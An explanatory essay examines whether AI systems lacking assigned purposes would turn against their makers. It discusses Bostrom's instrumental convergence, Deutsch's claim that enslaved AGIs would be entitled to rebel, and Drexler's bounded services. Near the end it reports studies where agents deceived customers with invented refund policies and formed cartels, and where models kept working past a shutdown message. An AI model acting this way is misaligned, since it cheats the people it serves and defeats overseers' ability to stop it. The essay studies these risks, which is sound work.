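# Would AI systems without a fixed, assigned purpose turn against their creators?

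## What it means for an AI system to have no assigned purpose

An AI system's assigned purpose is a goal or function that its makers or users set for it, rather than one it arrives at itself. In many of the best-known accounts of dangerous AI, the danger comes from the assigned purpose. People give a capable machine a goal, the machine pursues it further than they intended, and they cannot stop it in time. Some thinkers conclude that a general mind free to choose its own aims would have no reason to oppose its makers. Critics reply that it could still turn on them, for reasons that have little to do with who chose the goal.

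The mathematician Norbert Wiener told an early version of the classic story in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared automatic machines with the broom in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps carrying water until the boy who enchanted it nearly drowns. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might go bankrupt from a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that when a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that the "purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme case. He imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically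 every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips because a well-meaning team made a mistake in designing its goal system. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Removing a machine's purpose would at best prevent some of the harm Wiener described. His examples require both a badly chosen purpose and a machine that people cannot interrupt in time, and a machine without a purpose could be just as fast. Wiener also worried about something closer to rebellion. He compared the intelligent machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both clever and obedient, and thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". In that comparison, the trouble comes from demanding obedience, whatever the orders are.

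### Four things that people call a purpose

The simplest kind of purpose is an objective that designers fix in a system's code or training. A chess engine, for example, searches the finite tree of possible continuations from a position for a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search in full. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, points out that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design of 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to branches likely to reach "that immutable goal". Learning does not change this kind of objective, such as what counts as a win in a game. Wiener described checkers programs that reviewed past games and adjusted only the weight they gave to factors such as the mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had programmed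 it.

A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs software for a user, gets its purpose from a task in a prompt. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, give Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples. These agents plan, call tools and carry out long jobs, but they pursue "human-defined tasks under external evaluation". The task ends with the job, and the next user can give the same model an unrelated one. Prompts also leave gaps. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects a model working as an agent to fill in the details of vague instructions itself while controlling side effects in the world. Even a system with an assigned task therefore sets some small aims for itself.

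Developers also train values and a manner of conduct into their models, and these remain whatever the prompt contains, even if it is empty and assigns no task. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic hopes for in its assistant Claude. Anthropic gives the document a crucial role in training but concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. A character of this kind inclines a system towards some actions and away from others, but it is not a job that the system can finish. It is part of the system's starting dispositions, which are the preferences and tendencies that a mind has before it reflects on its aims, whether they come from evolution, design or training.

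Finally, a system may form an aim itself. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider (2025) ran language models in a continuous loop with a memory and a way to message a human operator. The prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want". An untasked agent is a general model that runs in a loop with tools or memory and has been told it has no task. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model first adopted the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", then took up the behaviour of ant colonies and designed a search algorithm modelled on them. The agent chose the topic of ants without being asked, but the aim of exploring is less clearly its own, since the prompt also described it as "designed for continuous exploration".

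The agents that Masumori and colleagues built also had something at stake, even though they received no task. The researchers gave each agent a fixed monthly budget and treated running out of it as death.

Experiments of this kind remove the task but leave the training in place, whereas philosophers who discuss free minds usually mean something stronger. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) notes that engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates without human guidance, as a self-driving car does when it works out how to reach an address safely. The car's goal is fixed and it chooses only the means. Totschnig reserves the term "full autonomy" for the capacity to decide one's own final goal. It is doubtful that the o3 run shows this capacity, and Szeider himself thinks the patterns he found probably reflect training data and architecture.

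### Narrow ability and narrow assignment

A chess engine is a narrow system, able to do only one kind of thing. Bostrom made the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was smart within a single domain. A coding agent may look just as single-purpose, but it is a task-bound system, meaning that people set it to work on a given task and intend it to do nothing else, though it may be able to do much more. A general system can learn and act across most kinds of problem, whether or not anyone has given it a goal, and people can still give it a very small job.

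Deutsch uses chess to illustrate the difference. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that thinks as people do, could learn to win at chess. It could also choose not to win, decide mid-game to play for the most interesting continuation, or invent a new game. A chess engine can do none of this because its designers left out the capacity for such ideas, and that omission is how it is able to play. An AGI that is ordered to play chess is restricted only by the order.

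A job can sound narrow and still require broad ability. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* gives the example of an elevator with a microphone and a speaker, trained only to get people to the right floor. Passengers might ask for the dentist, or for the floor below last week's party, and serving all of them well would take a good general grasp of language. *Evolutionary Transition* concludes that "each narrow task contains the general task". That seems too strong for chess, which engines play superbly without understanding language. It is more plausible for work done through open conversation, which includes much of what people now ask language models to do.

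A chess engine is safe because it cannot represent any action outside the game. A general system assigned to one task can act outside that task, so its safety depends on whether it keeps to the assignment. Bostrom thought that specialised superintelligences might be feasible, but that a general one would be capable of "independent initiative" and of making its own plans.

### What counts as opposition

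An AI system opposes its creators when it acts to harm them or to prevent them from correcting or stopping it. This does not require hatred, so a machine that disables its off switch to finish a batch of paperclips opposes its makers as fully as one that resents them. Refusal alone is not opposition. A system that declines to play chess has harmed nobody, and its makers can still switch it off.

Accidents can do just as much damage as opposition. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it because the assistant misunderstood the request. OpenAI classes this under "misaligned goals", together with assistants that pursue a wrong objective because of misalignment and assistants that a third party has misled, for instance through malicious instructions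 hidden in a website. The hidden instructions are a case of misuse, in which a person turns the system to harmful ends. Only misalignment proper could amount to opposition. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* suggests splitting the category for a similar reason, and notes that OpenAI has a separate heading, "execution errors", for tasks that a model understood correctly but carried out badly.

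Wiener's bottle factory story is only about an accident, since no part of the plant resists an owner who comes to shut it down. The paperclip story also begins with an accident, a programming mistake, but it becomes a story of opposition because the superintelligence Bostrom describes would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal. Having a goal is different from defending it against one's makers, and the claim that having one tends to lead to defending it needs an argument.

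### Final goals, instrumental goals and Bostrom's two theses

The argument starts by distinguishing final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with another goal. For example, someone may want money to pay for medical school, and want to attend medical school so that she can treat the sick. If she has no further reason for wanting to treat the sick, that is her final goal. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) remarks that Bostrom's book on superintelligence never seems to define "final goal", and explains final goals as an agent's reason for being, with everything else it does tailored to them. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, while an artificial agent might seek survival only as a means to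 another goal.

The word "goal" also has a more technical use. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes the popular framing of an AI as a rational agent that always seeks to maximise its expected utility, which is the value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In that framing, the goal is the quantity to be maximised. People who use the word this way will find the idea of a rational agent with no goal close to a contradiction, which may explain some of the misunderstanding in this debate.

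Most of the later discussion draws on two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so the thesis does not settle whether a superb planner with a silly goal would count as wise or fully rational. He allows some exceptions, such as a very unintelligent system, which may be unable to hold complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible and does not estimate how likely any particular goal is. Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence the goal one wants would be easy in practice.

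Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals are served by the same means. In Bostrom's formulation, there are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses these:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's present final goals intact
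- improving one's own reasoning and knowledge
- better technology
- resources

The argument for self-preservation is that an agent whose final goal extends into the future can, in many scenarios, make success more likely if it still exists then. It therefore has a reason to preserve itself now, even if it does not value existence for its own sake. It has a similar reason to keep its goals intact, because an agent that will want something else tomorrow is less likely to bring about what it wants today. A maker who tries to switch the agent off or rewrite its goal would therefore obstruct almost anything the agent might be trying to do.

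Who set the goal is not part of either thesis. Bostrom glosses final goals as "purposes" without implying that anyone assigned them, and the reasoning about survival applies equally to a goal that an agent picked up in training or chose itself. If he is right, removing an assigned purpose helps only when the mind is left with no final goals, or with better ones than its makers would have chosen.

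### The positions and the questions that divide them

Deutsch argues that a general mind that grows up free, as a member of an open society, will generally have no reason to become its creators' enemy. Others would keep even very capable systems bound to the tasks people give them, in line with OpenAI's statement that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Critics hold that removing the assigned purpose does not remove the danger, because a mind will still get aims from somewhere, and most aims give it reasons to want survival and resources. A fourth group seeks designs for systems that neither have a fixed goal nor choose one, and so have no aim of their own to defend against correction.

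Much of the disagreement is about whether a general mind would change the goals it starts with. Totschnig argues that it may well do so as its understanding of the world develops. He reports that the predominant view in the literature is that it could not rationally do so, because changing a final goal works against that goal. If the predominant view is right, a mind's starting dispositions determine what it will want, and letting it choose its own goals changes little.

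The other question is whether goals that nobody assigned would lead a mind into conflict with people. A mind free to revise its goals could still adopt some that people obstruct, and one that always kept its original goals might never have reason to conflict with anyone.

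## The case that a free general mind has no reason to rebel

Deutsch's argument begins with the philosopher Karl Popper's critical rationalism, which holds that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at explanations and then look for errors in them. Observation helps them reject a guess but does not supply it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch gives the example of an early human who watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. The watcher can learn the technique only by guessing what each step is for. Bayesian updating, which shifts confidence between hypotheses as evidence comes in, would not be enough, because it can only choose among guesses the watcher already has, or fine-tune them. Deutsch reserves "thinking" for processes that create explanations, and he holds that anything that thinks, whether a brain or a computer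 program, must do it in fundamentally this way.

### Why a thinking mind has no fixed function

"Objectives are ideas like any others", Deutsch writes, and a mind invents and improves them as it goes along. That is why his chess-playing AGI, unlike an engine, could decide not to win. It could even refuse to show that it can play, and if someone threatened to punish it for refusing, it could give in or rebel. An AGI therefore has "no specifiable functionality", by which he means that nobody can write down a fixed test of what counts as a successful output for a given input. Nor could anyone prove from the program's initial state what it will never think, because they would have to run it to find out.

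In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted this step. Following David Hume, he argued that a system's goals are separate from how well it computes. A machine set to find a new cure, he said, would not want to get up and walk around unless people had programmed it to want that. Deutsch replied that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. No one in 1900 would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would help supply the electricity people wanted in 2000, so a machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker could see why there should be no limits on knowledge, but asked why there should be none on goals. Deutsch answered that a creative system needs values to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy,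 and that it will eventually reach a dead end if it cannot change those values.

The uranium example makes a better case for unrestricted knowledge than for unrestricted goals, though its case for knowledge is good. An engineer who gives up on steam and turns to solar power has changed an instrumental goal, but she may want electricity just as much. Deutsch needs to show that a mind able to criticise its methods could not exempt its final goal from criticism. He may well be right about human beings, who sometimes decide that what they wanted was not worth wanting. Totschnig departs from the predominant view on whether this is true of every general mind.

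### Why Deutsch calls a forced goal slavery

In *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch argues that AGIs would be people by definition, because a program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not count as an AGI. In his view, it would be racist to deny personhood to a program that had all those abilities because it runs on silicon. Since AGIs would be people, taking the computer away from a running AGI would be murder, or at least false imprisonment or slavery. Programming a running AGI would be a form of education and also a debate, "moral as well as factual".

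If all this is right, people who give an AGI a purpose it cannot reject harm it. Deutsch compares an AGI that cannot help playing chess to a child whose parents raised him without the mental capacity to choose his own path. He thinks such a person would be "morally entitled to rebel", like any slave or victim of brainwashing, and that sooner or later some would. He told Pinker that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for an AI catastrophe to happen, although he guessed that people would not make the mistake of enslaving AGIs.

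This contradicts the common advice to build machines that are unable to harm humans, like the robots governed by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. Deutsch thinks that a mind which could not violate its constraints would lack creativity, and so would not be a general mind, and that a mind which kept its creativity would eventually free itself.

One could accept Deutsch's moral claim that an AGI has a right to freedom and still doubt his prediction that it would fight for that freedom. Pinker raised this doubt when he asked why a machine should care whether it was a slave. Human slaves were never content, whatever their owners claimed, but a machine without human drives might be. Deutsch answered that he would not call such a machine general, since a creative system "can't be obedient". That settles part of the question by definition. If a machine made useful discoveries for decades and never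 objected to its work, its owners would not mind that Deutsch didn't call it an AGI. His more substantial claim is that such a machine could not exist, because it would stop making discoveries.

### Why a free AGI would usually keep the peace

Deutsch claims only that there is "no reason to suppose" that an AGI created in a society of mostly decent citizens, and raised free, will in general choose to become an enemy of civilisation. He holds that the members of an open society, which in Popper's sense is one that lets people criticise and change its institutions, have no inherent tendency to violence, whether they are human or artificial. To avoid the "feared robot apocalypse", he would therefore give every AGI full human rights and the same cultural membership that humans have.

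The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued in the same book that such a being could not make a credible promise. A program that can back itself up has little to fear from prison or dismantling, so the usual penalties for breaking a promise would not deter it. Deutsch replies that copying is expensive, because an AGI has to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware it runs on. He adds that courts could fine an AGI, and that they already know how to deal with gangster bosses who send underlings to commit crimes and take the blame. But his main reply is that most people keep promises for reasons other than fear, and he thinks society could not work if fear were what made them do it.

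### How much danger Deutsch concedes

He accepts that some free AGIs will behave badly. "No doubt there will be AGI criminals", he writes, and AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". In *Creative Blocks* he adds that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm by turning to evil. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview, he says that because people are general-purpose explainers there is "no upper limit to the size of error we can make". He believes that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself, so on this account an AGI as dangerous as humans could end a civilisation.

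Deutsch claims that a free AGI should be no more likely to turn on its makers than a human from the same society, provided it gets the same rights and a decent upbringing. He told Pinker that there is no foolproof way to stop a creative mind from becoming immoral, but that societies are very good at it, since at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger. He thought the makers of the first AGIs could do even better, because they would have a stake in society's survival and would know they were doing something new. He added that lawmakers would also have to adjust the law, including education law.

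Deutsch offered the figure of one in 100 million in passing and without a source. In a world of eight billion people, it would mean about 80 dangerous individuals. The figure also describes minds that grow up separately, which software need not do. *Creative Blocks* points out that an AGI program could run on many computers at the touch of a button, and a million copies of one mind would start with any flaws the original had. In the Sana interview, Deutsch argues that an AGI would rarely want to clone itself, because the clone would need its own computer and would compete with the original for the same job. That is plausible for a contented AGI with property and a career but less so for one that wanted accomplices, and a person could still copy AGIs illegally.

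Deutsch has another reason to doubt the story of the paperclip maker. He argues that forcing someone's creativity into a single channel makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. As evidence, he points to early humans, who he believes could already think creatively. Yet almost nothing improved for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures trained children to dread any new behaviour. Their warped creativity led to stagnation rather than the unstoppable pursuit of a single goal.

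This is a conjecture about societies that suppressed novelty as such. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would have good reason to adopt a new idea that helped it make more. Deutsch himself lists "mentally warped (or enslaved) AGIs" among the weapons that enemies of civilisation might use, so he cannot think the handicap makes them harmless.

### Faster and better thinking

A human criminal has roughly the same mental powers as the people who try to catch him. Many who fear AGI expect it to think far faster than humans, or to have thoughts that humans never could. If they are right, "as dangerous as a human" understates the danger of even one bad AGI.

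Deutsch answers the worry about quality with the universality of computation. Any computer that can perform a certain basic set of operations can emulate the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. He says all thinking is computation, so a human brain can think anything that an AGI can, and the two could differ only in speed and memory. He expects technology to equalise those too. As he told Sana, a very fast AGI is an AGI with a fast computer, "and a human can have a fast computer". People have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying, and he expects faster hardware to speed up human thought as well.

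He also argues that speed matters less in some fields than in others. A pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking, but an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite will still wait three years. He and Pinker both doubted that an AI could improve itself in a runaway process for the same reason. It would have to do experiments to improve its hardware, and experiments take time however fast it thinks.

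Universality covers only what a computer can work out eventually, and in a conflict the time it takes may decide the outcome. A person with enough paper could in principle carry out every step of an AGI's reasoning, but would finish long after the AGI had acted. A fast computer would not close the gap, because the person would still read and judge its results at the speed of a human brain, whereas an AGI that moves to faster hardware thinks faster. To keep up, people would need to speed up the brain itself or join it closely to a machine. Deutsch expects humanity to be a combination of biological and artificial intelligence if it survives for another million years, but the danger he has to answer could come much sooner.

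If AGIs get the speed-up and people do not, Deutsch's argument about motive still holds, since a free AGI that thinks quickly has no more reason to hate its makers than one that thinks slowly. But his argument about danger becomes weaker. Societies can live with a few malicious people partly because everyone else can outnumber them and mostly keep up with them. One malicious AGI that did a year's planning in a day might do irreparable harm before any court heard of it, in which case even a rate of one in 100 million would not be very reassuring.

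Deutsch's best reply is that decent AGIs would be just as fast as the bad ones and could help police them. In *Creative Blocks*, he hopes for a similar outcome, a society in which intelligences with good ideas defeat evil ones, whatever they run on. This would work if many decent AGIs already existed when the first bad one appeared, but nothing in his argument guarantees that they would.

### Children and artificial minds

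Deutsch writes that creating an AGI is "much more akin to raising a child" than to any other programming task. His case depends heavily on this comparison, because the good record he cites comes from raising human children. Evolution has disposed children to become attached to the people who look after them, to be distressed when others suffer, and to care what their parents think of them. A good upbringing works largely through these tendencies, and an AGI would lack them unless its makers put them there or it somehow acquired them.

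The same difficulty affects the prediction of a slave revolt. Humans hate servitude at least partly because of how they evolved, so an AGI without human instincts might lack human resentment as well as human sympathy. A critic who says that AGIs would be too alien to raise well should hesitate to assume they would want to be free. Deutsch's argument faces the same difficulty because it depends on AGIs resembling humans in both respects.

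Critical rationalists reply that instincts do not decide what people do. *Creative Blocks* lists, among the abilities unique to the human brain, the understanding that "obeying its own inborn instincts can be morally wrong". People go on hunger strike and take vows of celibacy. Deutsch notes that people in the West once kept slaves, beat children bloody for disobedience and burned infidels before cheering crowds. Their descendants find such things appalling but can hardly have very different instincts, so most of the change must have come from ideas. An AGI could learn those ideas as a child learns a language, by guessing what other people mean and correcting its mistakes.

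This does show that the same instincts are compatible with very different ways of life. But everyone who argued against burning heretics had human instincts, and probably relied on his listeners' horror of pain. Nobody has yet seen a mind that started without such feelings reason its way to morality. People can also overrule their kinder instincts, as those who burned infidels overruled their pity for reasons that seemed good to them. The reply therefore also assumes that some moral ideas really are better than others, and that a mind that keeps criticising its ideas will tend to find the better ones. Deutsch seems to believe this, since he talks of continually improving "our own conception of 'good'".

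### Goertzel on raising a compassionate AGI

Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher who helped to popularise the term, also compares making an AGI to raising a child, but he does not rely on free criticism to make it good. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), the podcaster Liron Shapira asked him about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems values that are good for people. Goertzel, who has five children, said that one could raise a child like an attack dog or raise it to be warm and compassionate, and that the second is "not that hard". Shapira objected that it is difficult to tell how much of a child's compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in and that a loving upbringing only brings it out.

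Goertzel would therefore build the capacity into the machine. Its designers would put compassion and benefit to others among its top-level goals, give it an architecture that tries to understand itself and others, and then raise it by working with it on useful projects. Deutsch would leave the choice of objectives to the AGI and regards attempts to fix its values as brainwashing. Goertzel partly agrees, since he does not want to fix values permanently either. He warned of strange failures if people fixed the 2026 values of one slice of society in a very powerful system. He means the compassionate goals as starting dispositions, which he expects the AGI to keep because they are stable.

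Goertzel says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that an AGI that is already compassionate and has the right architecture will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. The argument works best for a system close to superintelligence, which could simulate the effects of a change to its own code before making it. He could not prove the same for a system barely as intelligent as a human.

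Goertzel also could not show that a nasty AGI would become kind as it grew more intelligent. "I've tried to convince myself it's the case and haven't quite managed to yet", he told Shapira. This is a significant admission from an optimist, because it means the outcome depends on whoever builds the first AGI. Goertzel calls the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading", but he grants that it is probably true in principle. He objects that it leaves out which combinations of intelligence and values people are likely to build. Bostrom's thesis is not meant to predict this, so the two men disagree less about whether it is true than about how much it matters.

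Goertzel also rejects Deutsch's view that humans can keep pace. He thinks it absurd to suppose that evolution brought the human brain near the limit of possible intelligence, just as it did not make the cheetah the fastest runner that physics allows. In his view, the most dangerous time will be between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when many people will try to control AGIs for their own ends. Deutsch would recognise the danger of a slave revolt in that period, but Goertzel worries at least as much about what the owners will do with obedient machines.

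Goertzel's own experiments do not yet test the parenting theory. His team has built OmegaCLAW, an agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite parts of its own code while it talks to a user. It sometimes breaks itself when it changes its code, so it now tests changes on a clone first. It also sometimes misreads what the user wants and does the wrong thing. These failures are accidents and show no sign of opposition to its creators, and Goertzel says the system is not intelligent enough to be dangerous. At the time of the debate, his team had not finished connecting the compassionate goal system to OmegaCLAW.

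### Stanley on minds without objectives

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist, reached a view close to Deutsch's by studying how search works. He and Joel Lehman wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, about what they call the myth of the objective. The podcast Brain Inspired describes his idea of open-endedness as pursuing ambitious aims by looking for what is new and interesting instead of heading straight for a defined objective. Evolution is the prime example, because it produced astounding organisms without aiming at any of them.

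According to *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates a review*, Stanley expects superintelligence to be open-ended too, and he thinks people who picture it as an optimiser will prepare for the wrong risks. He also doubts it would see much further into the future of technology than people can, because technology is too complex to predict and progress has to be incremental. If he is right, a superintelligence could not plan a takeover that relied on many inventions not yet made.

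Stanley, however, puts the probability of catastrophe above zero, without settling on a number, and regards open-endedness itself as the root of the problem. Deutsch says that nobody can know in advance what ideas an AGI will never contemplate, which makes this worry reasonable. The lack of a fixed goal removes one source of danger, but it also deprives people deciding on safeguards of one way to predict what an AGI will do.

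### Where current language models fit

Deutsch does not apply his argument to existing AI. He thinks giving Siri humiliating tasks would be weird but would not wrong it, because Siri is not a person. In 2025 he told Sana that language models let him write about twice as fast and that he hopes they will go much further. But he also said they are "nothing like" an AGI and are heading in almost the opposite direction. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts his idea that people are "universal explainers" and claims that language models only remix what already exists. This claim is about what the models can do, so later models could prove it wrong.

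Deutsch has agreed that a test proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would change his mind. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reported that the two spoke on 24 September 2025 about whether a language model might solve quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. In the test, as described in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, a future GPT-8 would have to solve the problem and explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the solution. Deutsch cares about the choice of problem because he thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", whereas a machine that turns prompts into output leaves that choice to somebody else.

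If current models are not people, giving them tasks is no crime, but Deutsch's argument also gives no reason to expect that an untasked agent running on such a model will be harmless. He expects free AGIs to behave well because they would be moral agents who belong to a culture, and he does not think a language model is such an agent.

It also leaves the makers of AI with a practical problem. Deutsch distrusts most tests for thinking, including the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. He told Sana that the sign of progress towards AGI would be a theory of what general intelligence is, and that it would not be "in the machine". His answer to Altman is hard to reconcile with that, because GPT-8's story about quantum gravity would be a sign in the machine. Without the theory, a company could keep assigning tasks to a system that had become a person,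 and so create the conditions for the revolt Deutsch fears. It could also give rights and resources to a system with none of the moral understanding he relies on.

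## The case for keeping AI systems bound to tasks

Deutsch's fear of enslaved AGIs applies only if people build minds that could choose their own aims and then give those minds orders. The engineer Eric Drexler would rather not build such minds, because he thinks people can get the benefits of general intelligence without them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services. Each performs some task, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or testing another AI system, and together they could do whatever an AGI could do. None would need to be an independent agent with plans for the world.

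### General ability without a general agent

Drexler thinks researchers studying advanced AI have borrowed too much from biology. They tend to picture a single mind that learns from its own experience, exists continuously and pursues goals in the world. Animals have to be like that because their minds evolved to guide them through life. Engineers can instead train a system on the pooled experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, copy it to new machines, and run it only when somebody wants it.

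Drexler argues that a collection of specialised systems could still learn to do new things, because the learning can happen during development. If AI lets people automate human tasks one after another, he reasons, it will also let them automate the tasks that make up AI research. AI could then speed up its own progress without any system rewriting itself. Development services would design, train and test a product such as a translation system, and the finished product would have no means of improving itself. When customers wanted something else, the development services would build another product. Drexler counts this capacity to supply new services as general intelligence, even though no single system has it.

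Some AI systems, such as self-driving cars, have to act in the world, and Drexler expects people to want other agents that plan and act. He treats these agents as products with stable, limited jobs. He sees no need for a self-modifying agent that combines every ability with open-ended goals, because customers value AI for its services and could get those more easily without such an agent.

Dividing up the work also gives developers more ways to control AI systems. They can decide what information a component receives, whether it remembers anything from one job to the next, and how much computing power it has, without understanding how it works internally. They can also have one system propose a design and a rival system look for faults in it.

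### Why a bounded task gives a system less to defend

Drexler argues that even vast knowledge of the world need not lead an AI system to behave strategically, so his case does not depend on keeping systems ignorant. A superintelligent translator, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but its job ends once it has translated the text. If its developers train it for efficiency as well as quality, any computation it spends on something else counts against it.

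He also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence has limits. If the thesis is right, even a superintelligent system could have a small goal, such as translating one page, that it will meet within the hour. Existing next year would do nothing to help it meet that goal. An agent has the strongest reasons to preserve itself and gather resources when its goal has no clear limit and concerns the indefinite future.

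Drexler disputes the claim that any sufficiently rational system must behave like a single-minded maximiser. The claim rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions will act as if it maximised expected utility. Drexler accepts the theorem but points out that its conditions are easy to meet. An agent that never does anything meets them, and so does an agent that acts only once, because a single choice cannot be inconsistent with another. Even if every service in a collection maximises something, the collection as a whole may not, especially when some services compete.

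These are good reasons to doubt that every highly capable system will resist its makers, but they do not show that systems given bounded tasks will keep to those tasks in practice. Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. He thinks people will probably build AGI unless someone actively prevents it, and that advanced services would make it easier to build. He also worries that agent-like behaviour could emerge from the interactions of many services without anyone designing it.

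Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, also favours task-oriented tools, and makes the stronger claim that a tool will not act to preserve itself unless people tell it to, because it has no concept of its own existence. In his view, a tool has no goals and obeys commands automatically, whereas a true agent produces and maintains itself, as organisms do, and its only final goal is its own existence. He thinks that people who expect a machine to resist shutdown to finish a job overlook that someone must also have given it the goal of letting nothing obstruct the job.

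### Safety from a lack of creativity

Critical rationalists have a separate reason for not fearing most AI, which *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* paraphrases before rebutting. They hold that non-general AI, including modern machine learning, follows a preset algorithm to solve a preset problem. On this view, such systems may carry some risk, but they cannot create new explanations, so they "won't be strategic, creative adversaries".

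Drexler would let a system know anything and limit its job to keep it safe. The critical rationalists rely on the system's lack of creativity, which makes its job almost irrelevant. If they are right, a non-creative system would be a poor adversary even if someone ordered it to conquer the world, and a creative system would be a person whom nobody has the right to bind to a task.

The rebuttal doubts that there is a clear line between general and narrow AI. It compares the two to humans and dogs, which differ in important ways but are similar enough that studying either teaches us about the other. It adds that people could lose control of their civilisation by handing its key functions to powerful systems that are not general. If there is no clear line, the safety that comes from narrow ability will fade as systems improve, and it will be hard to tell when it has gone.

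Current language models with definite tasks allow a rough test of these ideas. If a narrow assignment were enough to make a general system safe, a model with a clear job should do that job and nothing else.

### Agents told to make a profit

The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study of how AI models would run a vending machine. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School conducted the study with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business operations. They told each of 20 commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to maximise profit over a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and sodas, and had to find suppliers online, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and deal with complaints. In some runs an agent worked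 alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. The researchers did not tell the agents either to break rules or to follow them.

The agents were good at business, and many cheated. They refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation in the product, or by inventing company policies. Some fixed prices with their competitors. Three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, but it fell apart when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices. Soltes says the agents engaged in this misconduct deliberately to increase profits.

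The simulation also charged the agents for the text they processed, on top of a fee of $2 a day, so they had to pay for their own thinking. Their reasoning logs show that they first weighed refund requests carefully but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Drexler expects the pressure to save computation to keep a system focused on its task. It did so here, but the agents saved computation partly by giving less thought to whether customers deserved refunds.

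The agents' misconduct was directed at simulated customers and rivals, not at their creators, and nobody tried to correct the agents or switch them off. The agents had no instructions about ethics, so the study doesn't show how much of the misconduct a clear prohibition would have prevented. It does show that a general model given a definite commercial task can still use means that its owner might never have approved. A simple program that could only choose prices from a list might have set bad prices, but it could not have invented a refund policy or proposed a cartel.

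### Models told to solve maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) set a much smaller task than the large, open-ended one of making a profit for a year. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, a message told the model that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the group, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

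Nobody had told these models to preserve themselves, which is a problem for Bruiger's argument. He could reply that developers had done so indirectly, because they train models to finish what users ask for, and this may amount to training them to get around obstacles. That is plausible, but it would mean that developers can unintentionally give a tool the further goal of preserving itself, so the tool is less safe than he suggests.

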